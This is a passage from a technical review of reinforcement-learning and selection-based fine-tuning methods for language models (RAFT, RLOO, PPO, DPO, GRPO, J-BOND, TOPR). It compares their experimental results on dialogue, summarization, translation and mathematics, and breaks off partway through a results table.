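Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind first tested the idea on XSum, a dataset for summarizing news articles. They used a T5 language model, a best-of-8 target and 16 comparison samples per prompt. Forward KL alone raised the reward quantile clearly less than reverse KL alone. An equal mixture raised it about as much as reverse KL and brought the policy close to the target by both KL measures. In a second test, they repeatedly trained towards the best of 2 or 4 samples from an anchor, a copy of the policy that they updated every 1,000 steps. The reward kept rising, but it leveled off in runs with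 a fixed target of best-of-4, 8 or 16. At equal KL distance, the repeated and fixed versions had about the same quantiles, as the $n^M$ rule would suggest.

The practical version, J-BOND, needs three samples per prompt. Two come from an anchor whose weights are a moving average of the policy's, and the policy trains on the better of them by supervised fine-tuning. The third comes from the policy and receives a reward of $-\log 16$, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor samples, and zero otherwise. A median output scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, which matches the logarithm of its quantile (0.5).

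On Gemma 7B, Google's open-weight model, J-BOND obtained more reward at a given KL distance than REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline at any of four penalty strengths. Google then used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. The comparison used only the training reward, not human judgement. Half of J-BOND's main loss is a policy gradient, so the result doesn't show that imitation beats policy gradients. In the XSum test, which separated the two parts, adding a policy gradient to imitation improved results.

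### The value of wrong answers

Plain selection ignores failures. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this keeps training stable and what it gives up. Suppose that correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and that the policy $\pi$ trains repeatedly on a fixed batch from an older policy $\mu$. REINFORCE without any correction then maximizes

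$$\sum_{y\text{ correct}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\text{ wrong}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y).$$

The first sum cannot exceed zero and is largest when the policy reproduces the correct samples in their original proportions. The second has no upper limit. Each time a wrong answer becomes ten times less likely, the objective rises by 2.3 times that answer's weight, even if the policy has already stopped producing it. Training can keep lowering these probabilities until it damages the model. Fresh samples prevent this because answers the policy no longer produces don't appear in the batch.

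Dropping the wrong answers leaves only the bounded part of the objective. The drawback is that training then only moves the policy toward the successful part of the old policy, so new samples are needed before it can improve much further. In theory, that target is already perfect when a verifier does the scoring, since every answer in it is correct. In practice, the model is trained on a handful of correct answers per problem and has to generalize from them, and the discarded wrong answers contain information about what to avoid.

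Le Roux and colleagues propose a compromise called TOPR. It gives correct answers full weight, as in supervised fine-tuning, and multiplies the weight of each wrong answer by $\pi/\mu$, capped at 1. A wrong answer's weight therefore shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for one pass over 16 sampled solutions to each GSM8K problem, without a KL penalty. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and PPO soon stopped improving. Training on correct answers alone was stable but ended well below TOPR. TOPR also outperformed correct-only training on MATH and over several rounds of resampling.

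They also varied the relative weight of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy peaked when correct answers carried 10 to 20 percent of the total weight and fell markedly once they carried more than half. On GSM8K, they also tried keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for samples drawn at random. It worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce. These experiments show that discarding failures can reduce accuracy, at least when training reuses a large batch. This is consistent with the equivalence with REINFORCE, which covers only the first step on fresh samples.

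### Whether fine-tuning on curated data is reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make a broader claim. They argue that SFT on any filtered dataset maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The argument starts by rewriting the expected reward as an average over samples from the reference model and then applies the inequality $z\ge1+\log z$ to the probability ratio:

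$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,r\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[r\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)\Big].$$

With rewards of 1 or 0, the only part of the right-hand side that depends on $\theta$ is the log-likelihood of the accepted samples, which is the SFT objective. The derivation is correct, and Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that the connection is old. It goes back to work on reward-weighted regression in the 1990s and 2000s.

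The bound is exact at the start, when all ratios are 1, and loosens as the policy improves. For example, if a prompt has a success rate of 0.05 and the policy learns to give only correct answers, each 20 times as likely as before, the true success rate rises to 1 but the bound rises only to $0.05\times(1+\log20)$, or 0.20. Starting from a success rate of 0.5, the bound would reach 0.85. A high value of the bound guarantees good performance, but a low value is weak evidence of poor performance, especially on the hard prompts where improvement matters most.

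Maximizing the bound can also lead to the wrong policy. Qin and Springenberg consider two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. If the data contain both equally often, a third of the successes come from the worse action. SFT copies that proportion and succeeds 83 percent of the time, whereas reinforcement learning would learn to always choose the better action. Each further round of sampling from the trained policy and fine-tuning on the successes doubles the odds of the better action, and after five rounds, counting the first, the success rate is 98 percent. The claim in the title therefore describes repeated rejection sampling much more accurately than a single pass over a fixed dataset.

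Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each example with the probability ratio between a delayed copy of the policy and the reference model, and they limit the weights to avoid extreme values. This variant scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 64.1 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and beat plain SFT on the same data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* applies the same framework to a method that weights examples by token probabilities. It proves that this method gives a tighter bound than plain SFT, but also finds that training is unstable on some tasks. The improvements from these corrections imply that plain SFT is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

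Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training on fresh samples with a reward model often beats likelihood training on fixed preference data. They find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. When it is, a reward model can learn from fewer examples than a policy could, and it narrows the search to policies that do well by a relatively simple standard. This is an argument against a single pass over curated data, but not against RAFT, which also scores fresh samples with a reward model.

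### Exact learning, correct rewards and a capable starting model

The strongest results above describe a policy that learns its target exactly. Russo also bounds the effect of imperfect learning. If the training loss over a whole answer exceeds its minimum by $\Delta$ nats, the language model's success rate lies within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the target's. An excess of 0.02 nats can therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. For an answer of 500 tokens, an excess of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats, which can lower it by up to 50 points. These are worst cases, but the theory guarantees little for long answers even when the training loss per token is close to its minimum.

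The results also assume the reward is correct. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores raises both equally on average, so half of the gain in the score is error. True quality still rises in this case, but it can fall when errors are more extreme, as another of Russo's examples shows. In it, ninety-nine options have an average reward of 0.5, with results mostly near 0 or 1, and one option reliably scores about 0.9. A fairly high threshold for success favors the reliable option, but a threshold close to 1 favors the erratic ones, and imitating the successes then lowers the average reward. An inconsistent judge could have the same effect on a language model.

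Finally, selection works only if the model sometimes produces good answers. Davis and Recht point out that every version of policy gradient has the same limit, because an answer that never appears can't receive a reward. The missing solutions have to come from elsewhere, such as the hints in STaR or the human-written solutions in RFT.

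## Experiments with rewards learned from human preferences

In theory, imitation and policy gradients should perform similarly, but only if the policy reaches its target and the reward is correct. Neither condition holds in experiments with a learned reward model. On dialogue and summarization, RAFT has beaten PPO in two studies and lost to RLOO in one of them. But PPO's results vary so much between research teams that a win over PPO means little unless we know how the team trained it.

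### RAFT and PPO on dialogue

Dong and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person has marked one of two replies as better. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies from 112,000 conversations, then trained the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model further with either RAFT or PPO. Both methods used the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives results on 4,608 test prompts. Perplexity is measured on the preferred replies, and variety is the share of distinct words within stretches of 100 words.

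| | Reward | Perplexity | Variety | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies in the dataset | 1.873 | – | 0.624 | 154 |
| SFT model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 0.597 | 145 |
| PPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 2.077 | 4.156 | 0.597 | 128 |
| PPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 2.16 | 4.469 | 0.598 | 125 |
| RAFT, 8 samples | 2.143 | 3.921 | 0.605 | 146 |
| RAFT, 32 samples | 2.294 | 4.031 | 0.611 | 156 |

With 32 samples per prompt, RAFT obtained more reward than PPO and had lower perplexity. A weaker KL penalty brought PPO closer in reward but raised its perplexity to 4.469, whereas RAFT with 8 samples reached nearly the same reward with a perplexity of 3.921. RAFT balanced the two measures better only above a reward of about 1.85. Its first rounds change the model considerably, and Dong and colleagues concede that it may not outperform PPO when developers want only a slight adjustment. The evidence on diversity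 is weak, since RAFT used slightly more varied words but PPO had a higher share of distinct two-word sequences (0.262 to 0.258).

GPT-4 and seven people then compared replies to 100 test prompts. The people did not know which model wrote each reply, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders.

| RAFT with 32 samples against | Judge | RAFT wins | PPO wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\beta=0.1$ | GPT-4 | 65 | 32 | 3 |
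| PPO, $\beta=0.1$ | People | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| PPO, $\beta=0.05$ | GPT-4 | 69 | 28 | 3 |
| PPO, $\beta=0.05$ | People | 44 | 32 | 24 |

The first human result is far too lopsided to be chance, but the second could be. Excluding ties, the second split was 44 to 32, and judges with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The human judges and GPT-4 also disagreed about which PPO model was the stronger opponent.

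The reward gap of 0.217 is too small to explain the judges' 66 to 14 preference for RAFT. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives RAFT's reply a 55 percent chance of winning, but the judges who picked a winner chose RAFT 82 percent of the time. RAFT's replies were 22 percent longer, which may have helped. Length can't be the whole explanation, because PPO with the weaker penalty wrote equally short replies and did much better with the same judges.

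RAFT also trained faster, in 5 to 7 hours, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours on the same eight GPUs.

### How fair the comparison was

RAFT updated all 7 billion parameters. PPO ran out of memory when Dong and colleagues tried that, so they trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The comparison is a fair test of what a team with these eight GPUs can achieve, but it is weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves, because LoRA may have limited what PPO could learn. LoRA normally reduces the computation each update needs, so it probably did not cause PPO's longer running time.

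The team tried three penalty strengths and two learning rates for PPO and took most other settings from TRL, an open-source training library. They varied RAFT's settings more widely, including the number of samples and the temperature. PPO also drew only one reply per prompt, so the methods did not use equal numbers of samples per prompt.

Numerical precision may also have affected the results. Dong and colleagues trained in BF16. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that PPO could collapse at low precision because the critic failed to fit the rewards, so its PPO runs used 32-bit numbers. The PPO models in the RAFT experiment did not collapse, but an inaccurate critic could have made them perform worse.

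The small reward model constrained both methods. The team chose it only because of PPO's memory needs, so in this respect the design favored PPO.

### RLOO against RAFT with equal samples

Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere asked whether a simpler policy gradient could beat both methods. They trained Llama-7B on HH-RLHF, and the open model Pythia-6.9B on both HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, so it was more than twice as large as the one in the RAFT experiment. GPT-4 compared the outputs for 1,000 test prompts with reference summaries or with the dataset's preferred replies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, where $k$ is the number of samples per prompt.

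| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, $k=4$ | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, $k=2$ | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Per-token policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

These results support Dong and colleagues' finding that RAFT outperforms PPO, since RAFT with four samples won by 6, 13 and 31 points. But REINFORCE also beat PPO, and RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons that used equal numbers of samples. PPO was therefore a poor representative of policy-gradient methods in this setting.

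The size of RLOO's lead over RAFT is less certain than its direction. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about two points. Only two of the six gaps are clearly larger than that: 9.9 points for Pythia on dialogue with two samples, and 4.7 points on TL;DR with four. This standard error accounts only for the choice of test prompts, and results could also vary between training runs.

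PPO, which scored 32 percent on dialogue with Llama, looks like a failed baseline. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO and 62 for RAFT with four samples. When a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, PPO's entire reply was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." GPT-4 had to choose the more helpful response, so such short replies lowered PPO's score. DPO's replies averaged 104 tokens, which may have raised its score. The comparison between RLOO and RAFT is more reliable because their replies were similar in length.

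Ahmadian and colleagues searched three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT and two for PPO, but they ran RAFT under very different conditions from its original experiment. Dong and colleagues had sampled up to 32 replies per prompt and used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues sampled at most four and settled on a rate twenty times lower. By the earlier KL formula, the best of four samples lies at most 0.64 nats from the current policy and the best of 32 at most 2.5, so each round in the later experiment aimed for a much smaller change to the policy.

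RAFT also gained more than RLOO from extra samples. Going from two to four samples raised RAFT's average win rate from 56.1 to 59.5 percent, while RLOO's rose only from 61.3 to 61.9. The gap might narrow further with 16 or 32 samples, but neither team tested RLOO with that many.

Methods that use the same number of samples can also differ in computation. RLOO trains on all $k$ outputs and RAFT on one, so with four samples RLOO's updates process four times as many outputs. Comparing methods at equal numbers of samples is still sensible when generation takes most of the time.

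### Why RLOO gets more from each sample

With two samples, RLOO's loss is

$$L_{\text{RLOO}}=\frac{R(x,y_+)-R(x,y_-)}{2}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)\Big],$$

where $y_+$ has the higher penalized reward. RAFT's loss is just $-\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)$. RLOO thus adds a push against the worse output and scales both pushes by the reward gap.

Suppose one prompt has outputs with rewards of 2.0 and 1.9, and another has outputs with rewards of 2.0 and −1.0. RAFT trains on the higher-reward output for each prompt, with equal weight. RLOO gives the outputs weights of ±0.05 in the first pair and ±1.5 in the second. RLOO's unequal weighting makes sense if the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model, since people would then prefer the higher-reward output 52 percent of the time in the first pair and 95 percent in the second. The drawback is that RLOO, unlike RAFT, depends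 on the scale of the rewards.

The difference is sharpest once training has succeeded. At the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the derivation of DPO implies that

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log Z(x),$$

which is the same for every output. All penalized rewards tie, so RLOO gives every sample a weight of zero and stays where it is. RAFT has to pick one of the tied outputs and raises its probability at full strength. Such pushes cancel on average, but each of them moves the policy away from the solution.

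Ahmadian and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty for Pythia on dialogue. At $\beta=0.1$, RLOO and RAFT ended equally far from the reference model, but RLOO obtained more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT obtained less reward than RLOO and also moved further from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ can change which output RAFT selects but can't make the update smaller, which may explain these results.

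They also added random noise to the rewards, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. At 3 and 5, RAFT's true reward fell far more than RLOO's. Independent noise makes each RLOO update less precise, but it averages out of the gradient. In RAFT, it can change which output scores highest and is therefore used for training. If rewards and noise are both normally distributed, selection keeps 71 percent of its expected gain in true reward when the noise has the same standard deviation as the rewards, and 20 percent when its standard deviation is five times as large.

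Dong and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about noise, but they compared RAFT with PPO. They drew 32 samples per prompt and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards. In some runs they also added an offset shared by all replies to a prompt. RAFT trained almost as well as it had without these changes, while PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward. A shared offset cannot affect the ranking of replies to a prompt, but it disturbs PPO's critic. It would also cancel in RLOO, whose baseline comes from other replies to the same prompt. The two results are compatible because RAFT tolerates noise better than PPO but worse than RLOO.

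### Machine translation

ReST also outperformed PPO, by a larger margin. Gulcehre and colleagues used each method to train models to translate German into English, with a reward model that scores translations without a reference.

| Method | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 | 16 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |
| ReST, one round of sampling | 77.8 | 16 million |
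| ReST, two rounds of sampling | 83.1 | 32 million |

PPO also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while ReST's score did not change. PPO therefore changed the translations without raising the reward much, and its reward was slightly lower than that of fine-tuning on unfiltered samples (71.9). The PPO setup came from an earlier translation study, and the small gain suggests that it did not suit this task. The experiment is good evidence that ReST works, but we can't infer much from it about how far a well-tuned policy gradient method would fall behind.

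People rated the ReST models above the supervised model, but Gulcehre and colleagues report no human ratings of PPO. A ReST variant that added a critic and a KL penalty to the loss also did well in the human ratings, although it received a lower reward than plain likelihood training. Gulcehre and colleagues think these additions prevented overfitting to the reward model.

### PPO against DPO

In 2024 the debate turned to DPO, which is simpler than RAFT because it needs no sampling. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) argues that PPO had lost earlier comparisons because it was poorly implemented. The researchers normalized PPO's advantages, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored the results with a reward model not used in training.

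| Method | Separate reward | Wins against the SFT model | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29% | 34% |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 0.611 | 53% | 16% |
| DPO on the policy's own samples | 0.678 | 54% | 13% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 13% |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated PPO's responses better than ordinary DPO's 42 percent of the time and worse 30 percent of the time. Against DPO trained on the policy's own samples, the figures were 36 and 28 percent. RRHF, the method closest to RAFT in this test, did not improve on the SFT model. The three changes to PPO raised the reward on dialogue only from 0.706 to 0.718, so they explain little of its success there, but they mattered far more for programming.

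Other teams found the opposite ranking on the same dataset. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) compares the methods on a smaller Pythia model. The next table gives win rates against the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

| Source | Base model | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Llama-7B | 32.0% | 61.9% |
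| *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 55% |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* | Pythia-2.8B | 45.5% | 51.5% |

The base models and judging prompts differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. But DPO's lead over PPO ranges from slightly below zero to 30 points, a wider spread than most gaps between methods within a single study. In the experiment with Pythia-2.8B, PPO scored 46.2 percent, below its SFT model, while best-of-n sampling without further training reached 49.0 percent. PPO is therefore a weaker baseline in some of these experiments than in others.

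When DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, it can favor outputs that nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, and the only comparison in the data prefers output 1 to output 2. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once output 2 has a probability of zero, however the policy divides the rest. The policy could then give output 1 a probability of 0.1 and output 3 a probability of 0.9, even if the reference model never produces output 3. PPO cannot arrive at this policy, because its KL penalty would be infinite.

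Tests on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, support the same conclusion. After DPO, Llama 2 7B gave safe replies in 55.4 percent of cases when the starting model had not been trained on similar data, and in 71.8 percent after additional SFT on safe replies. With several rounds of fresh samples, DPO reached 99.9 percent, about the same as PPO's 99.5 percent, but its replies were much less helpful than PPO's.

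### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since moved towards methods without a critic, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The main competing methods for preference rewards are now GRPO and versions of DPO that train on fresh samples.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how recently the model needs to have generated those samples. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 real user requests, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For DPO, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring samples for each prompt. They compared the models on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, with an older GPT-4 model and GPT-4o as judges.

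| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, samples from the starting model only | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

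Updating the sampling model helped far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Updating it every ten steps worked nearly as well as every step on three of the four measures, but training became too unstable at an interval of 100 steps. This is encouraging for RAFT, which also trains for a while on each batch it generates. But DPO learns from the worst sample as well as the best, so the result does not show that training on the best samples alone would work as well. Lanchantin and colleagues also often saw DPO diverge suddenly until they changed a setting in the Adam optimizer.

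In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found a clearer lead for GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 user requests, with and without having the models write a plan before each answer. GRPO's average score over seven benchmarks was usually 1 to 3 points higher than PPO's and about 5 points higher than DPO's. The table shows results for the models that answered without a plan. The chat score is the average of three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100.

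| | Llama, chat | Llama, creative writing | Qwen, chat | Qwen, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.1 | 75.2 | 12.0 | 61.9 |
| DPO | 19.3 | 78.3 | 19.0 | 70.5 |
| PPO | 25.2 | 71.3 | 26.5 | 69.7 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 84.2 | 31.0 | 60.9 |

GRPO led on chat with both models. On creative writing, it was best with Llama and worst with Qwen, scoring slightly below the SFT model. An overall ranking therefore hides large differences between tasks. DPO came last on chat. This fits the findings of Lanchantin and colleagues, because Bhaskar and colleagues drew DPO's preference pairs from the initial model and did not refresh them.

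Neither of these comparisons included RAFT. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) tests a related idea, supervised training that weights answers by their reward. This method scored higher than DPO on HH-RLHF for all but one of the Llama models, where it was about 0.5 percent lower. The evaluation again used a reward score, supported by comparisons with the dataset's answers, and the baseline was DPO rather than GRPO. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) directly compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a counting task with a verifier, and reports a lead of 8 to 11 points for GRPO.

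For preference rewards, the evidence now favors methods that keep sampling from the current policy and also learn from the worse outputs. RLOO, GRPO and regularly refreshed DPO all do this, and no consistent ranking among them has emerged. The evidence on RAFT comes mostly from Ahmadian and colleagues, who found it a few points behind RLOO with small numbers of samples. DPO on fixed pairs did worst in the recent tests, and PPO can rank almost anywhere, depending on its implementation. Developers can also combine imitation with a policy gradient, as Google's J-BOND does.

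### How judges and reward models affect the ranking

The choice of judge can change which method scores higher. In the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, continuously refreshed DPO beat GRPO on Arena-Hard by 62.8 to 59.1 when the older GPT-4 model was the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO won on the same benchmark by 54.3 to 50.4.

Length affects the size of an improvement even more. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO shortened the model's answers by 44 percent. The raw win rate rose only from 69.4 to 72.2, while the length-controlled rate rose from 59.4 to 77.1. More commonly, raw win rates overstate an improvement, since reward models often favor long answers. In the study by Bhaskar and colleagues, GRPO lengthened the answers of Llama-based models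 by about 170 words. Many older comparisons, including those on HH-RLHF, made no statistical correction for length.

How methods rank can also depend on when training stops. In the same Qwen experiment, GRPO's reward rose from 36.7 at step 150 to 45.2 at step 450, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, so the researchers reported the model from step 150. A method that improves quickly may rank higher at that point than at a later one. Selecting checkpoints by training reward, as Ahmadian and colleagues did, does not prevent this.

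Human judgement could settle some of these questions, but researchers have collected little of it. The direct comparison of RAFT and PPO used 100 prompts. Ahmadian and colleagues relied on GPT-4 and did not check its judgements against those of people. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a blind human test on 50 prompts, but it compared models with and without a written plan rather than different training algorithms.

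Most of these experiments also use only one reward model for each base model and dataset, so their results can't show whether a method is better in general or just suits the reward model's errors. Most of the policies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, a size at which a single modern server can train GRPO, so the experiments don't reach the scale where memory savings matter most. The results are most useful for choosing a method for a small model with a similar reward, and much less useful for predicting which method would work best on a model a hundred times larger.

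## Experiments with rewards from checkable answers

In the preference experiments, a method could rank higher because it learned more from its samples or because it suited a particular reward model or judge. Problems with checkable answers remove much of this doubt, since correctness is both the training reward and the test measure. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone came within a point of GRPO in a large mathematics experiment but trailed it by 8 to 11 points in a smaller one on number puzzles. The experiments differed in several ways, including how often the policy drew new samples and how many problems it trained on, and researchers have separated the effects of only some of these differences.

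### What a verifier makes clearer

A verifier marks each answer right or wrong regardless of the other answers in the batch. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that training software often subtracts the batch average from a reward model's scores, so the same answer can count as good in one batch and bad in another. For example, an answer that scores 1.8 is above average beside one that scores 0.9 but below average beside one that scores 2.1. Because a verifier's labels don't shift in this way, researchers can train one model only on right answers and another only on wrong ones, and measure what each kind contributes.

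The test is still imperfect because a verifier has to find the answer in the text before checking it. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Lakshya Chaudhry first used a rule that accepted only one answer format. On 49,600 sampled solutions to number puzzles, the rule marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong, and the model had solved nearly a quarter of the puzzles that the rule labeled hard. Chaudhry replaced the rule before training any models.

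One control run tested the effect of format alone by rewarding the model for stating a final answer, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy rose from 42.5 to 60.3 percent when answers were sampled randomly, but fell from 67.3 to 63.7 percent when the model always chose the most likely token. Sampled accuracy can therefore improve because the model learns to finish its answers properly, even if its reasoning gets no better.

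### RAFT against policy gradients on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues, whose team included three of RAFT's creators, compared RAFT with several policy-gradient methods and with iterative DPO, which builds new preference pairs from the policy's own samples in each round. They took problems from NuminaMath, which has about 860,000, from school exercises to olympiad questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, and the general-purpose LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct.

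In each round, the policy generated four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. Rewards were 1 or −1, so several solutions to a problem often tied for best, and RAFT kept all the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled solutions per problem.

| Method | Trains on | Qwen 7B | LLaMA 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | 48.8 | – |
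| RAFT | Correct answers | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | All answers | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | All answers | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | Correct answers | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | All answers, unless they score the same | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | All answers, unless they score the same | 56.4 | 28.5 |

With Qwen, RAFT achieved 88 percent of GRPO's improvement over the starting model, and RAFT++ achieved 99 percent. With LLaMA, the figures were 84 and 95 percent. Learning from wrong answers did not always help, since REINFORCE, which does learn from them, beat RAFT with one model but did worse than RAFT with the other.

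Xiong and colleagues tuned the settings of every method, which makes this a fairer comparison than most of the dialogue experiments. But they report a single figure for each method and model, with no spread across repeated runs, so a gap of 0.2 points means little. They also measure accuracy on randomly sampled answers, so better formatting may account for some of the improvement over the starting models. This matters less when comparing the trained models with each other.

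### How RAFT++ limits repeated updates

RAFT++ samples and selects in the same way as RAFT and changes only the loss. It adds PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ and clipping. Because every training example is correct, every token has a positive weight, and the quantity to maximize for an answer $y$ simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(\rho_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\big)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min(\rho_t,\;1+\epsilon).$$

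The first update on a batch has the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning divided by the answer's length. In later updates, a token stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20 percent more likely, as in PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$. Plain RAFT has no such limit and keeps increasing the probability of the same tokens for as long as it reuses the batch.

Clipping restricts rare tokens most in absolute terms. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the clip applies, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This makes it harder for an unusual step in a correct solution to become common.

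### Why training on correct answers slows down

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but then slowed markedly, and GRPO overtook it. On both models, the policy's entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, and progress slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a policy with low entropy keeps generating similar solutions and so rarely finds new ones to learn from.

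In a test of this idea on LLaMA, raising the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 percent made entropy steadier and improved the model's performance late in training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a higher limit also allows larger updates.

The way a language model assigns probabilities helps explain the loss of entropy. The model gives each token $v$ a logit $z_v$ and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If it sampled token $y$, the derivative of that token's log-probability is

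$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(y)}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}1-\pi(y) & \text{if } v=y,\\ -\pi(v) & \text{if } v\neq y.\end{cases}$$

Rewarding a sampled token therefore lowers the logits of all the others, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. Penalizing a sampled token raises the logits of all the others. Suppose tokens A and B lead to correct solutions and token C leads to a wrong one. The table shows the probabilities after one gradient step of size 1.

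| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After rewarding A | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| After penalizing C | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

If answers A and B are correct and C is wrong, rewarding A reduces the probability of B as much as that of C, whereas penalizing C raises the probability of both A and B. The most likely alternative gains the most, so penalties also concentrate probability to some extent. Zhu and colleagues note that an entropy bonus, a common remedy for this concentration, is less selective because it lowers the probability of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones, whether or not they make sense.

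### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested the two halves of the reward separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight samples per problem. One version trained only on the model's correct answers, with nearly the same loss as RAFT++, and another trained only on its wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

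| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 |
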